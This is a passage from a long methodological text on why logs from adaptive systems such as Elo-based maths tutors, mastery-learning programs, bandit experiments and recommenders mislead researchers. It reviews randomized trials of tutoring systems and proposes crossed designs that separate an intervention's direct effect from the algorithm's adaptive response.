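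Timing can help the operator tell whether the users or the algorithm changed. Participants changed their behaviour within a single five-minute session, whereas an algorithm that retrains once a day cannot respond until the next update. Timing is much less useful on systems that update every few minutes, such as ByteDance's. The operator can also compare reactions to the same song, in the same position, before and after the announcement. If the share of listeners who like it jumps immediately, the listeners have probably changed.

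Deliberate changes in behaviour can also cause an adaptive response. Suppose the video service adds to its reminder that late-night viewing affects the next day's recommendations. Some viewers might then skip late-night videos they enjoy to avoid being recommended more of them. As long as the policy stays at p(0), the lost viewing is part of the reminder's direct effect. The next retraining will treat the skips as evidence of dislike and may rank those videos lower for everyone, including people who never skipped them. Any further fall in viewing this causes is an adaptive response, even though it began with viewers who were trying to change their recommendations.

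## Log data from adaptive tutoring systems

Teachers and developers look for signs of improvement in a tutoring program's logs of exercises and answers. But the program chooses the exercises according to how well each student has been doing. A student who improves gets harder exercises or stops practising the skill, so accuracy and completion figures depend partly on the program's rules.

### How the program picks an exercise

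Many programs give each student an ability rating and each exercise a difficulty rating on the same scale. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, turns the two into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 75% when ability is 1.1 units above difficulty.

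The program has to estimate both ratings from the answers. Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic, adapted a method that Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system*, give the basic version. After each answer:

new ability = old ability + K × (score − expected score)

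new difficulty = old difficulty − K × (score − expected score)

Suppose K is 0.2, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If the expected score is 0.75, a right answer raises the ability rating by 0.05 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.15. A child who gets three answers right for every wrong one therefore keeps the same rating.

The program then looks for an exercise with the desired chance of success. Math Garden aimed for an average of 75%, to make the exercises challenging but not too difficult (Klinkenberg et al., 2011, *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model*). In ten months, 3,648 children completed over 3.5 million problems, or about 960 each.

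### A lesson that disappears from the accuracy figure

Suppose a teacher's lesson raises a class's ability by 0.5 units while the program targets 75% success. Assume that the difficulty ratings are correct and stay fixed. With K = 0.2, the average student's record looks like this:

| | True ability | Estimated ability | Difficulty of exercises | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 75% |
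| Just after it | 0.50 | 0 | −1.10 | 83% |
| About 20 exercises later | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.85 | 79% |
| About 40 exercises later | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.72 | 77% |
| Much later | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 75% |

A teacher who compares accuracy a month before the lesson with accuracy a month after will probably find no difference. The lesson's effect shows up in the fourth column, where the exercises are 0.5 units harder, just as the new picture's appeal showed up in the advertising algorithm's bids. The program has updated its estimate of each student under the same rule, so the increase in difficulty is a fast response and part of the lesson's direct effect.

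Math Garden's scoring and settings make the lesson's effect harder to isolate. Children can now choose an easy, moderate or difficult setting, with success rates of 90%, 75% and 60%. By the formula above, switching from easy to difficult makes a child's exercises 1.8 units harder, more than three times the change that the lesson caused. If the lesson made children confident enough to switch, their accuracy would fall sharply.

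The score also depends on speed. A right answer after 8 of the allowed 20 seconds earns 0.6 points instead of 1, and a wrong answer usually subtracts 0.1. A lesson that only makes children faster would therefore raise their ratings, and the system would give them harder exercises, which could lower their accuracy.

Math Garden also raises K when a child keeps scoring above or below expectation. Vermeiren and colleagues show one learner's record, in which the rating moved in larger steps after the learner repeatedly beat the expected score. In such a system, the jump in accuracy after a lesson may end sooner than in the table.

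### When the difficulty ratings drift

Exercise difficulty can measure the lesson's effect only if the difficulty scale stays fixed. In the basic Elo method, an exercise's rating loses every point that a student's rating gains. If all students improve, the ratings cannot distinguish their improvement from the exercises becoming easier.

Suppose 900 students practise on 100 exercises, and a lesson raises every student's ability by 0.5. If K is the same for students and exercises, the sum of all the ratings cannot change. Once the ratings have settled, the students' ratings have risen by only 0.05 and the exercises' ratings have fallen by 0.45. The students now get exercises that are 0.5 units harder, but these are rated only 0.05 higher than the ones they got before, so the difficulty column also shows almost none of the lesson's effect.

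The drift can also affect a child who never had the lesson. If the child returns after a long absence with an old rating of 0, the program serves exercises rated −1.10. The true difficulty of these exercises is now −0.65, so the child's chance of success is about 66% instead of 75%. This is an adaptive response, because the program's stored difficulty ratings have changed, and it is also interference between students.

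In one game, the average difficulty rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years. One regular player's rating fell with it, so the child seemed to be getting worse. Vermeiren and colleagues explain that this drift makes comparisons over time misleading but does not affect comparisons between learners at one moment.

Math Garden solved the problem by updating exercises in pairs. The program changes difficulty ratings only when a child does better than expected on one exercise and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse. It moves one rating up and the other down by the same amount, which keeps the average fixed. Only about 35% of answers lead to such an update, which is enough for a site that collects about a million answers a day. After the change, the average difficulty stabilized and the regular player's rating began to rise.

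The fix assumes that the average difficulty of the exercises does not change. If a website redesign made every exercise easier to read, the program would record the improvement as growth in the children's ability.

### Students who leave once they have learned

Many programs use mastery learning, in which students practise a skill and move on once they meet a criterion, such as three right answers in a row or an estimated 95% probability that they know the skill. Researchers often judge these programs by learning curves, which plot average performance against the amount of practice. The students who learn fastest leave the data first, so the curve can fail to show improvement even when every student is improving.

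Here is an invented example with three groups of equal size. Each group's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points per session, and a group moves on once it reaches 75%. The figures in brackets are what students would have achieved if they had stayed:

| Session | Fast group | Middle group | Slow group | Average in the log | Average if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
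| 2 | (85%) | 75% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | (90%) | (80%) | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The curve from the log is flat, and a developer might conclude that the exercises teach nothing.

Suppose a lesson adds 5 points to every group's starting accuracy. The middle group finishes after one session and the slow group after three. Average accuracy in the second session is still 70%, because only the slow group is left. The benefit is easier to see in the amount of practice, since the three groups together need five sessions instead of seven.

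*Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models* (Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek, 2016) demonstrates the same problem by simulation. The simulated students' ability rose by 0.15 units with every attempt. When all the students did every exercise, the learning curve showed clear improvement. When they stopped after three right answers in a row, the curve became much flatter and noisier. *The Complex Dynamics of Aggregate Learning Curves* (Nixon, Fancsali and Ritter, 2013) gives earlier examples of curves distorted this way.

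Plotting a separate curve for each group of students who needed the same number of sessions removes much of the distortion, because each curve then follows the same students throughout. Some researchers instead estimate a learning rate for each student. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (2024) examines how much these rates vary, using 821,890 observations from over 15,000 students who used the mathematics tutor MATHia. Comparing each student's attempts with their earlier ones avoids mixing fast and slow learners, but students who leave early still provide little data on their progress.

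When students choose how long to practise, the bias can go the other way. Suppose half the students always get 50% right and the other half 80%. The average starts at 65%. If half the weaker students give up and all the stronger ones stay, it rises to 70% although nobody has learned anything. An encouraging message that kept the weaker students practising would then seem to lower accuracy.

Completion figures have a similar weakness. If a program defines mastery as three correct answers in a row, a student who guesses on true-or-false questions has about a 51% chance of reaching it within ten questions and a 79% chance within twenty. Almost everyone will eventually reach it if the program keeps supplying questions. Accuracy at the end of practice is also poor evidence of learning, because the last three answers before mastery are correct by definition.

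### How adaptive data distort student models

A student model is the part of a tutoring system that estimates what a student knows. Developers usually compare models by how well they predict answers in old logs, but an earlier model's estimates often determined which answers those logs contain.

The stopping rule alone can distort even a correct model. Knowledge tracing, a common student model, assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. It has four probabilities: knowing the skill at the start, learning it at each exercise, slipping despite knowing it, and guessing correctly without knowing it. Pelánek and colleagues generated answers from this model and then fitted the same model to them:

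| | True value | Fitted to 20 answers per student | Fitted with a stop after three right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learns it at each exercise | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slips | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guesses correctly | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

A researcher who took the last column literally would think that most students already knew the skill but got it wrong half the time.

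The order of exercises creates a different problem. If every student does the same exercises in order of difficulty, the answers depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The answers would be the same whether both rose by 0.5 at each step or neither changed. Researchers therefore can't use the log to distinguish rapid learning from no learning unless they know the difficulty from another source or some students do the exercises in a different order.

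Choosing exercises by difficulty also makes good and bad models look alike. If every exercise has exactly a 75% chance of success, a model that uses only the average success rate makes the same predictions as a perfect model. Pelánek and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment on their geography website, which randomly assigned users to four versions. The versions combined adaptive or random choice of the place to ask about with adaptive or random choice of the wrong answers offered. They compared four simple models on 200,000 to 250,000 answers per version. In more adaptive versions, the models' predictions were less accurate and the models differed less in accuracy. The ranking also changed between versions, with a model based on each student's average and one based on each question's average swapping places.

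Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, point out a feedback loop in which the model that chooses the questions also affects the data used to compare models. Pelánek and colleagues used the same approach in simulations where one model chose the questions and the others only made predictions. Data collected by the best models barely distinguished a model that grouped questions into skills correctly from one that made mistakes in the grouping, while data collected by worse models distinguished them clearly. The small differences would still matter to students, because a program with the wrong grouping could leave out practice they need.

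Some of a tutoring program's mistakes may never show up in its log. If the program wrongly treats fractions as a prerequisite for percentages, it will offer percentages only to students who have mastered fractions. The log will then contain no attempts at percentages by students who haven't mastered fractions, even though some of them might have succeeded.

Pelánek and colleagues recommend choosing some exercises at random from a reasonable set, and they expect this to have a negligible effect on students' experience. These random exercises are probes in the sense used earlier. They would also help measure the effect of the teacher's lesson, because accuracy on a fixed set of randomly assigned exercises does not return to 75% when ability rises.

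### Counting the practice that students need

A model can predict students' answers well without helping them. *Your model is predictive* (González-Brenes and Huang, 2015) therefore measures how much practice a program would assign and how well students would do afterwards. The method replays a student's recorded answers until the model predicts at least a 60% chance that the next one will be right. It counts the exercises up to that point as the effort and the share of right answers after it as the outcome.

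They applied this to a commercial mathematics tutor for middle schools, with about 1.2 million observations from 25,000 students. One comparison concerned two ways of dividing the exercises into skills. Predictive accuracy here is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen right answer as likelier to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one:

| Division of the exercises | Predictive accuracy | Exercises per student | Right answers afterwards |
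|---|---|---|---|
| 27 broad skills | 0.69 | 55.7 | 41% |
| 90 narrow skills | 0.74 | 88.1 | 36% |

The narrow skills give better predictions, but students would need 58% more practice for a slightly worse outcome. In another test, González-Brenes and Huang selected skills for which their model estimated no benefit from practice. The model still reached a predictive accuracy of 0.85, only by distinguishing hard skills from easy ones.

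Effort and outcome are much closer to what a teacher cares about, but the method has the limits of any replay. The students kept practising after the point where the program would have stopped, and that extra practice may have improved their later answers. The method also needs those later answers, which this tutor recorded because it was not adaptive. A program that stops at mastery records few or none. González-Brenes and Huang present their measures as a complement to randomized trials, for use when an experiment is not feasible.

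### Teachers who move students on early

Teachers can override a tutoring program, for example by moving a student to a new topic before mastery. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, studied such overrides in logs from Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. The logs cover 4,460 students in 18 American high schools over two school years, with different students each year. The software divides algebra into short sections, and students' work on them ended in four ways:

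| How work on the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student mastered it | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Student ran out of problems and the software moved them on | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Student stopped using the software | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Overrides were rare overall, and the software moved students on without mastery far more often than teachers did. But in Texas the teachers' share of sections rose from 3% to 14%.

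Teachers did not choose these students at random. Israni and colleagues found three patterns, which varied by state and year. Some teachers moved students who had fallen behind. In the three states with the most overrides, about 40% of overrides happened after at least three quarters of the student's classmates had finished the section. Other teachers moved a whole class on the same day, or moved nearly every student who started a particular section out of it. Overrides were more common in the second half of the school year, perhaps because state tests were approaching. Differences between schools accounted for 30% of the variation in overrides in the first year and 43% in the second, while differences between students accounted for 3% and 1%.

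In the raw data, students whose teachers moved them more often tended to gain more between the start-of-year and end-of-year tests. Within classrooms, the relationship was reversed. Students a teacher had moved at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test (margin of error 0.06) than classmates no teacher had moved. Adjusting for the earlier test and for characteristics such as sex, race and family income barely changed the estimate.

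Comparing students within classrooms is more credible because it removes differences between schools and teachers. However, it can't show the effect of moving a whole class, because no students are left for comparison. The estimate therefore comes from classes where the teacher moved only some students, many of whom were probably already behind. An autumn test can't fully measure how much a student is struggling in March, but the teacher can see this struggle, and it also predicts a low final score.

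Israni and colleagues calculated that if an unmeasured difference of this kind were as important as the earlier test, plausible effects would range from −0.29 to −0.01. So the overrides may have done real harm or almost none, and a stronger unmeasured difference could explain the whole gap.

The estimated effect also varied widely between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and was positive in some. Skipping a section a student already understands is a different intervention from skipping one the student can't do, but both appear in the log as the same override. Developers could add a field for teachers to enter their reason when they move a student, and store it with the program's estimate of the student's skill at that moment. Researchers could then at least compare students whom teachers moved for the same reason.

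## Randomized trials of tutoring systems and of teachers who use them

We can't tell from logs what would have happened if a teacher had not moved a student, because teachers choose whom to move. Studies of how much classes use a tutor have the same weakness. Schaaf, Rolfes and colleagues, in *The effect of the frequency of use of an intelligent tutoring system*, followed 940 students in 55 German classes for a school year. Students who used the tutoring system Bettermarks more often did not learn significantly more. But teachers decided how much to use it, and a teacher whose class is struggling may well assign more practice.

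Randomly assigning the tutor, or the help around it, solves this problem but leaves another. The tutor usually adapts its choice of exercises to students in every group, so the measured effect includes both the effect of the help and the effect of the different exercises students get because of it.

### Human help around a working tutor

In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested glasses that show a teacher, in real time, which students need help with a maths tutoring program. The trial covered 286 middle-school students in 18 classes with eight teachers. Some classes had a teacher wearing the full glasses, some had a teacher wearing glasses without the advanced analytics, and the rest used the tutor as usual. Students learned most with the full analytics, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed. But each condition averaged only six classes, so one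 unusual class could have changed the estimates noticeably.

Glasses without the analytics produced more than half of the gain, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site. Students worked more diligently when they saw the glasses, whether or not the teacher was using them. Tes, a British education magazine, adds that students were less likely to "game" the program, for example by clicking through hints until the answer appeared. Without the glasses-only condition, the researchers would have credited the analytics with an effect that probably came from students feeling watched.

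The trial did not vary how the tutor chose exercises. A student who stops gaming the tutor gives it more accurate information, and a student who gets help from the teacher may get harder exercises sooner. If the tutor's rules stayed the same, its reactions to both students are fast responses, and the measured gain includes their effects.

*Teacher noticing and student learning in human-AI partnered classrooms* later looked at what teachers did with such a tool in ten classes. Opening a student's detailed analytics was more strongly associated with learning than looking at or visiting the student. This comparison was not randomized, and it adjusted for students' interactions with the tutor, which could remove from the estimate any benefit that came through better practice.

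A follow-up project runs until June 2027 in about 60 classes. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), one experiment will compare live analytics with static ones, and another will add recommendations about which students to help. Both experiments vary the teacher's tool without changing the tutor's rules.

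Human help can also improve the log without improving the test. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading platform for elementary schools, with 174 and 181 children. The control groups used the platform alone. The others had a human tutor beside them who encouraged them but did not teach reading. These are the estimated effects of adding the tutor:

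| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the platform per week | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Stories read per week | +71% | +80% |
| Reading score, in standard deviations | −0.05 | −0.13 |

Neither effect on reading scores is statistically significant, and the trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Taken alone, the platform's log shows a large rise in engagement, but in the first district the increase was about 22 minutes over the whole study, which also gave the platform very little new data to adapt to.

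### The Cognitive Tutor trial and potential mastery

The logs that Israni and colleagues used to study teachers' overrides come from a much larger trial, which John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, reported in 2014. It covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly chose which would use Cognitive Tutor Algebra I for two years. The other schools kept their existing algebra courses. A separate algebra test served as the outside measure. These are the effects in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error:

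| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | +0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | +0.19 ± 0.3 |

The What Works Clearinghouse rated the high-school study as meeting its standards without reservations (*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale*, 2016). Only the second-year effect in high schools is distinguishable from zero, by a small margin.

The trial tested a whole curriculum, including textbooks, so it can't isolate the effect of the software's choice of exercises. The logs show that students mastered a slightly smaller share of their sections in the second year, yet the estimated effect rose. This is weak evidence against the idea that the tutor works mainly by making students master each section, although schools may have learned to use it better in other ways.

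Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, asked whether the tutor helps less when it promotes students who run out of problems before mastering a section. Students who mastered most of their sections were stronger before the trial began than those who did not, and would probably have scored higher even without the tutor, so comparing the two groups' scores would not isolate the tutor's effect.

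They used principal stratification, a method that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002. It sorts students by what they would do if they got the tutor. Each student has a potential mastery, the share of sections they would master with the tutor. Students in the control group have one as well, although nobody observes it, and the lottery makes its distribution the same in both groups apart from chance. For each level m of potential mastery:

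effect(m) = average of [score with the tutor − score without it] among students whose potential mastery is m

Here is an invented example with two levels:

| Potential mastery | Score with the tutor | Score without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| Low | 50 | 42 | +8 |

The tutor helped students who mastered less more than it helped those who mastered more. Among students who used the tutor, the high-mastery group scored 20 points higher than the low-mastery group, but without the tutor the gap would have been 24 points. The 20-point gap is therefore not evidence that mastery makes the tutor work.

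The third column is the difficult one because control students never used the tutor and so have no mastery records. Sales and Pane predicted their potential mastery from earlier test scores and other characteristics, which explained about 39% of the variation. They found that the raw share of mastered sections was a poor measure because students who worked on harder sections mastered fewer of them, so they applied the Rasch model described earlier, treating each section as a test question.

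Their analysis covered 5,308 high-school students in the second year. A student at the 75th percentile of potential mastery gained 0.083 standard deviations less from the tutor than a student at the 25th percentile. The 95% interval runs from −0.212 to +0.045, so the data are also compatible with no difference. If the model is right, the data rule out a much larger benefit for students with higher potential mastery.

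To check the model, Sales and Pane created a fake control group by copying the treated students' results, so that the true effect was zero for everyone. The model correctly found no relationship. This result is reassuring, but it can't confirm the model's predictions for real control students.

The result doesn't show that promotion without mastery is harmless. Frequently promoted students were weaker from the start, and the tutor may help weaker students more. Sales and Pane also left out sections that ended because a teacher moved the student, so their findings don't apply to overrides. To measure the effect of the mastery rule, researchers have to vary it at random. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues did this in the tutoring system ALEKS (*Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*).

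### Changing the interface, the content or the order of exercises

In *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, presented in July 2026, Reddig, Gupta and colleagues randomized the interface of an algebra tutor at a technical college in Georgia. The 110 students were in nine sections of one course, all with the same instructor. One version showed every step of a problem and required students to complete them all. Another showed only a box for the final answer, but students could add steps if they wanted help. A third began with all the steps and removed them as the student's estimated mastery rose.

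Students with the answer box earned final grades 9.8 percentage points higher than students who saw every step (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0) and completed 239 more problems. The third version raised grades by an estimated 7.6 points, but this effect was not quite statistically significant.

Reddig and colleagues' mediation analysis attributes only about 28% of the answer box's effect on grades to students completing more problems, with an interval from −1% to 137%. They still conclude that the answer box raised grades primarily through the extra problems, because the rest of the effect, 6.7 points, was not statistically significant. But a non-significant effect can still be real, and this one is more than twice as large as the part that ran through the extra problems. The 28% is also uncertain because nobody randomized how many problems students completed, and motivated students may both practise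 more and get better grades.

All three versions used the same adaptive rule for choosing problems, but they gave it different information. When a student types only a final answer, the tutor gets less information about each step, so it may choose different problems next. The mediation analysis counts problems but doesn't account for which ones the tutor chose, so any effect of that choice would be part of the remaining 6.7 points. The course grade is a fairly good outside measure, although the instructor could see on a dashboard how much each student had practised.

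A second trial tested changes that developers had made to a tutor after studying its logs. Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, started from the records of 103 earlier students of MathTutor, a middle-school program. Learning curves suggested, for instance, that reading a point between two grid lines on a graph is a separate skill from reading one on a line. The developers added exercises for such hidden skills, introduced a new rule for choosing exercises, and let the tutor complete steps that a student had already mastered.

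In the trial, 123 students used the original and the redesigned tutor for three short sessions each, in random order, with tests before, between and after. The results depend on who does the measuring:

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the test, as a share of the full score | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Total skills mastered, estimated from the tutor's log | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Average mastery per skill, estimated from the log | 66% | 68% |
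| Active minutes in the tutor | 31.6 | 38.9 |

The difference in total mastery is highly significant, but the differences in test gains and in average mastery per skill are not. Students seem to have practised more skills without learning each one better. The test may have missed part of the benefit, since it had no questions on reading between grid lines. Still, the log alone would have made the redesign look like a clear success. The redesign introduced the new content and the new selection rule together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

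Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the choice of exercises in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem, using the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot to update its estimate of what the student knew.

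Among the 770 students analyzed, those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without digital devices (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, so doing more problems can't explain the difference. Students with the adaptive sequence spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains nearly all the benefit, but they acknowledge that engagement was not randomized, so other differences between students could account for its association with exam scores.

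This trial is the clearest evidence here that a tutor's choice of exercises affects learning. But it compared two ways of choosing exercises without any change in teaching, so it can't show how the algorithm would respond to a teacher's new lesson. In another recent trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), British students who entered a tutoring chat were randomly connected to either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM under human supervision.

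No published trial appears to have tested a teacher's intervention with both a frozen tutor and an adapting one. Existing trials vary the help around a tutor or the tutor itself, so they can't separate a lesson's direct effect from the effect of the tutor's adaptive response.

### When practice scores and exams disagree

In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without GPT-4, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the harm on the exam.

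A school that judged the ordinary chatbot by practice scores would have adopted a tool that reduced learning. Students probably learned less because they let the chatbot do the work, which is a different problem from an algorithm re-optimizing around an intervention. Testing students on something the tutor can neither answer for them nor adjust is a precaution against both.

Even a trial with a good outside measure of learning can cover several versions of a tutor. In a two-year study of 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) randomly assigned whole grades to practise with Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions. Practising with Khanmigo raised scores on the district's maths test by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without the AI tutor.

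The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. On 29 January 2026, during the trial's second year, Khan Academy changed the software so that Khanmigo opened by default. The second-year average therefore covers two versions of the product, as the Facebook experiment covered several versions of the feed.

Khan Academy also imported each student's latest scores from the district's test, which was the outcome measure, and used them to choose what the student practised next. If a teacher's lesson raised the winter score, it would also change the spring exercises, and the spring score would reflect both the lesson and the changed exercises.

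### Experiments that change their own assignment

Some educational experiments use a bandit algorithm to assign students to conditions. The algorithm might begin by giving two explanations equally often, then give more students the one that seems to work better. Fewer students get the worse explanation, but each assignment depends on earlier results, which violates an assumption of standard statistical tests.

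In a 2019 paper, Anna Rafferty, Huiji Ying and Joseph Jay Williams used simulations and data from earlier educational experiments to study the effects of assigning students to conditions adaptively. Students did better on average, but the experiments needed at least twice as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and false positives were about twice as frequent as they should have been.

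A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose explanations A and B each lead to a right answer half the time. The first student gets A and the second gets B. The third has an 80% chance of getting whichever did better, or a 50% chance of each if they tied. Each explanation's measured success rate then averages 46.25% instead of 50%. If A's first student answers wrong, the algorithm will probably not try A again, and A's measured rate will stay at 0%. If that student answers right, the algorithm will probably try A again, which tends to lower A's average.

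The experiment loses power mainly because the groups are unequal. If the algorithm gives 90% of students the same explanation, the experiment needs about 2.8 times as many students as one with equal groups to estimate the difference with the same precision.

Drift can cause a larger error. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the students who arrive in the second week are weaker, and by then the algorithm favours B:

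| | Right answers with A | Right answers with B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Week 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Both weeks | 34 of 60 (57%) | 66 of 140 (47%) |

A looks 10 points better overall because more of its students came in the first week. Comparing the explanations within each week removes the error. Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy turned this idea into a general method in 2020. It estimates the difference separately for each batch of students, within which the assignment probabilities stay fixed, and then combines the estimates.

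Another correction divides each result by the probability that its condition would be assigned at the time, like the reweighting of Bing's ad data. A few results with large weights can dominate the estimate. In 2021, Vitor Hadad and colleagues showed how to reduce the influence of such results and still get reliable confidence intervals. Both approaches work only if every condition keeps some chance of selection, so the experimenter should set a minimum probability in advance.

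An experimenter can also test whether the explanations differ at all by replaying the experiment. The computer keeps each student's recorded answer, reruns the bandit's assignments thousands of times, and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears. Replay failed earlier because a different policy would have produced different data, but here the recorded answers can be reused because the hypothesis being tested is that every student would have given the same answer with either explanation.

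## Experimental designs that measure the algorithm's response

An experiment can separate an intervention's effect from the algorithm's response to it only if it varies the intervention and the algorithm's policy independently, which none of the tutoring trials did. An operator who can train and store copies of the algorithm can use a crossed design, which assigns each combination of intervention and policy to a separate group of people.

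### The crossed design

The operator first has to produce the two policies. Before the reminder launches, the video service makes two copies of its ranking algorithm and randomly picks two training groups of equal size. The first copy serves a group that gets the reminder and retrains only on that group's data. The second copy does the same for the other group, which gets no reminder. After a month, the first copy approximates p(1) and the second approximates p(0).

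The service then freezes both copies and randomly assigns a third set of users to four cells: with or without the reminder, on p(0) or p(1). It keeps these users' data out of training. In the earlier example, users on p(0) would average 42 minutes without the reminder and 37 with it, and users on p(1) would average 46 without it and 43 with it. The service can use these four figures to calculate the direct effect of −5 minutes, the adaptive response of +6 and the interaction of +2.

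The two copies need separate training data because a model trained on pooled data differs from one trained on either group alone, as Si shows. Each copy then has less data to train on, as in the data-diverted tests of Brennan and colleagues.

A simpler version stores the launch-day policy and compares it with the live one a month later, but a frozen policy goes stale as users and content change. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) reports a significant gain from retraining a click model after a month. Suppose that after a month the launch-day policy would give 39 minutes without the reminder and 34 with it. Among people with the reminder, the live feed beats the frozen one by 43 − 34 = 9 minutes, but only 6 of these are a response to the reminder, and the other 3 come from ordinary retraining, which p(0) also received. In the crossed design, both copies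 stop learning on the same day and go stale over the same period, so the comparison is fair if the test is short.

How long each stage should last depends on how fast the algorithm learns. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes an offline method for profiling how well a recommender retains old patterns and how quickly it adapts to new ones when it retrains.

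The design misses part of the response on systems that learn an embedding for each user. The first copy wasn't trained on the test users' reactions to reminders, so the test measures only what the algorithm learned from other people. Swapping policies among members of the training groups wouldn't fully solve this, because nobody has spent the same month both with and without the reminder. The test users are also new to the reminder, so a short test provides little information about people who have had time to get used to it.

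### How many users the four cells need

Suppose each cell has n users, and viewing has a standard deviation of σ across users. The reminder's average effect across the two policies compares half of all users with the other half, so its standard error is σ/√n. The direct effect compares only two cells, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is 2σ/√n, twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size.

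With σ = 60 minutes, these are the numbers of users needed in all four cells for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% level:

| Effect | Size in minutes | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder's average effect on the two policies | −4 | 7,100 |
| Direct effect | −5 | 9,000 |
| Adaptive response | +6 | 6,300 |
| Interaction | +2 | 113,000 |
| Total effect | +1 | 226,000 |

A test with 10,000 users would probably detect that the reminder works and that the algorithm offsets it, but it couldn't show whether viewing rises or falls overall. An operator who needs only the total effect can put everyone in the two relevant cells, which halves the number of users needed to measure it.

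These calculations treat the users as independent, but everyone on p(1) shares one trained model. If results vary by chance across copies trained on equivalent data, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, comparing one p(1) with one p(0) adds a standard error of 1.4 minutes to the estimate of the adaptive response, however many users take part. Five copies of each policy, trained on different users, would reduce this to 0.6 minutes. This variation affects the estimate of the direct effect much less, because both of its cells use the same policy. It adds as much error to the total effect as to the adaptive response, so in this example the number of trained copies matters at least as much as the number of users.

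### A crossed experiment with image generators

No platform appears to have published a full crossed test on a live recommender. In a good example from another field, people adapt and the models stay fixed, rather than the reverse. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some participants got DALL-E 2 and others got its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer.

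The researchers later ran the prompts from these two groups on both models. They ran them all in the same period so that later changes to the models couldn't distort the comparison. These are the average similarities to the target, measured from the old prompts on the old model:

| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

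Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the gain to the better model and half to the better prompts. That split comes from changing the model first and then the prompts. If the prompts change first, the prompts account for 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the model accounts for 88%. The interaction is 0.0060, more than a third of the gain, because long prompts help mainly when the model can follow them.

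The interaction is also probably real. The published p-value for the old prompts implies a standard error below 0.0015 for the model's effect. If the new prompts give similar precision, the interaction's standard error is about 0.002. The error is small because each prompt ran on both models, so differences between people largely cancel. A feed operator can't make the same comparison with stored viewing histories, because they don't show how long someone would watch a different feed.

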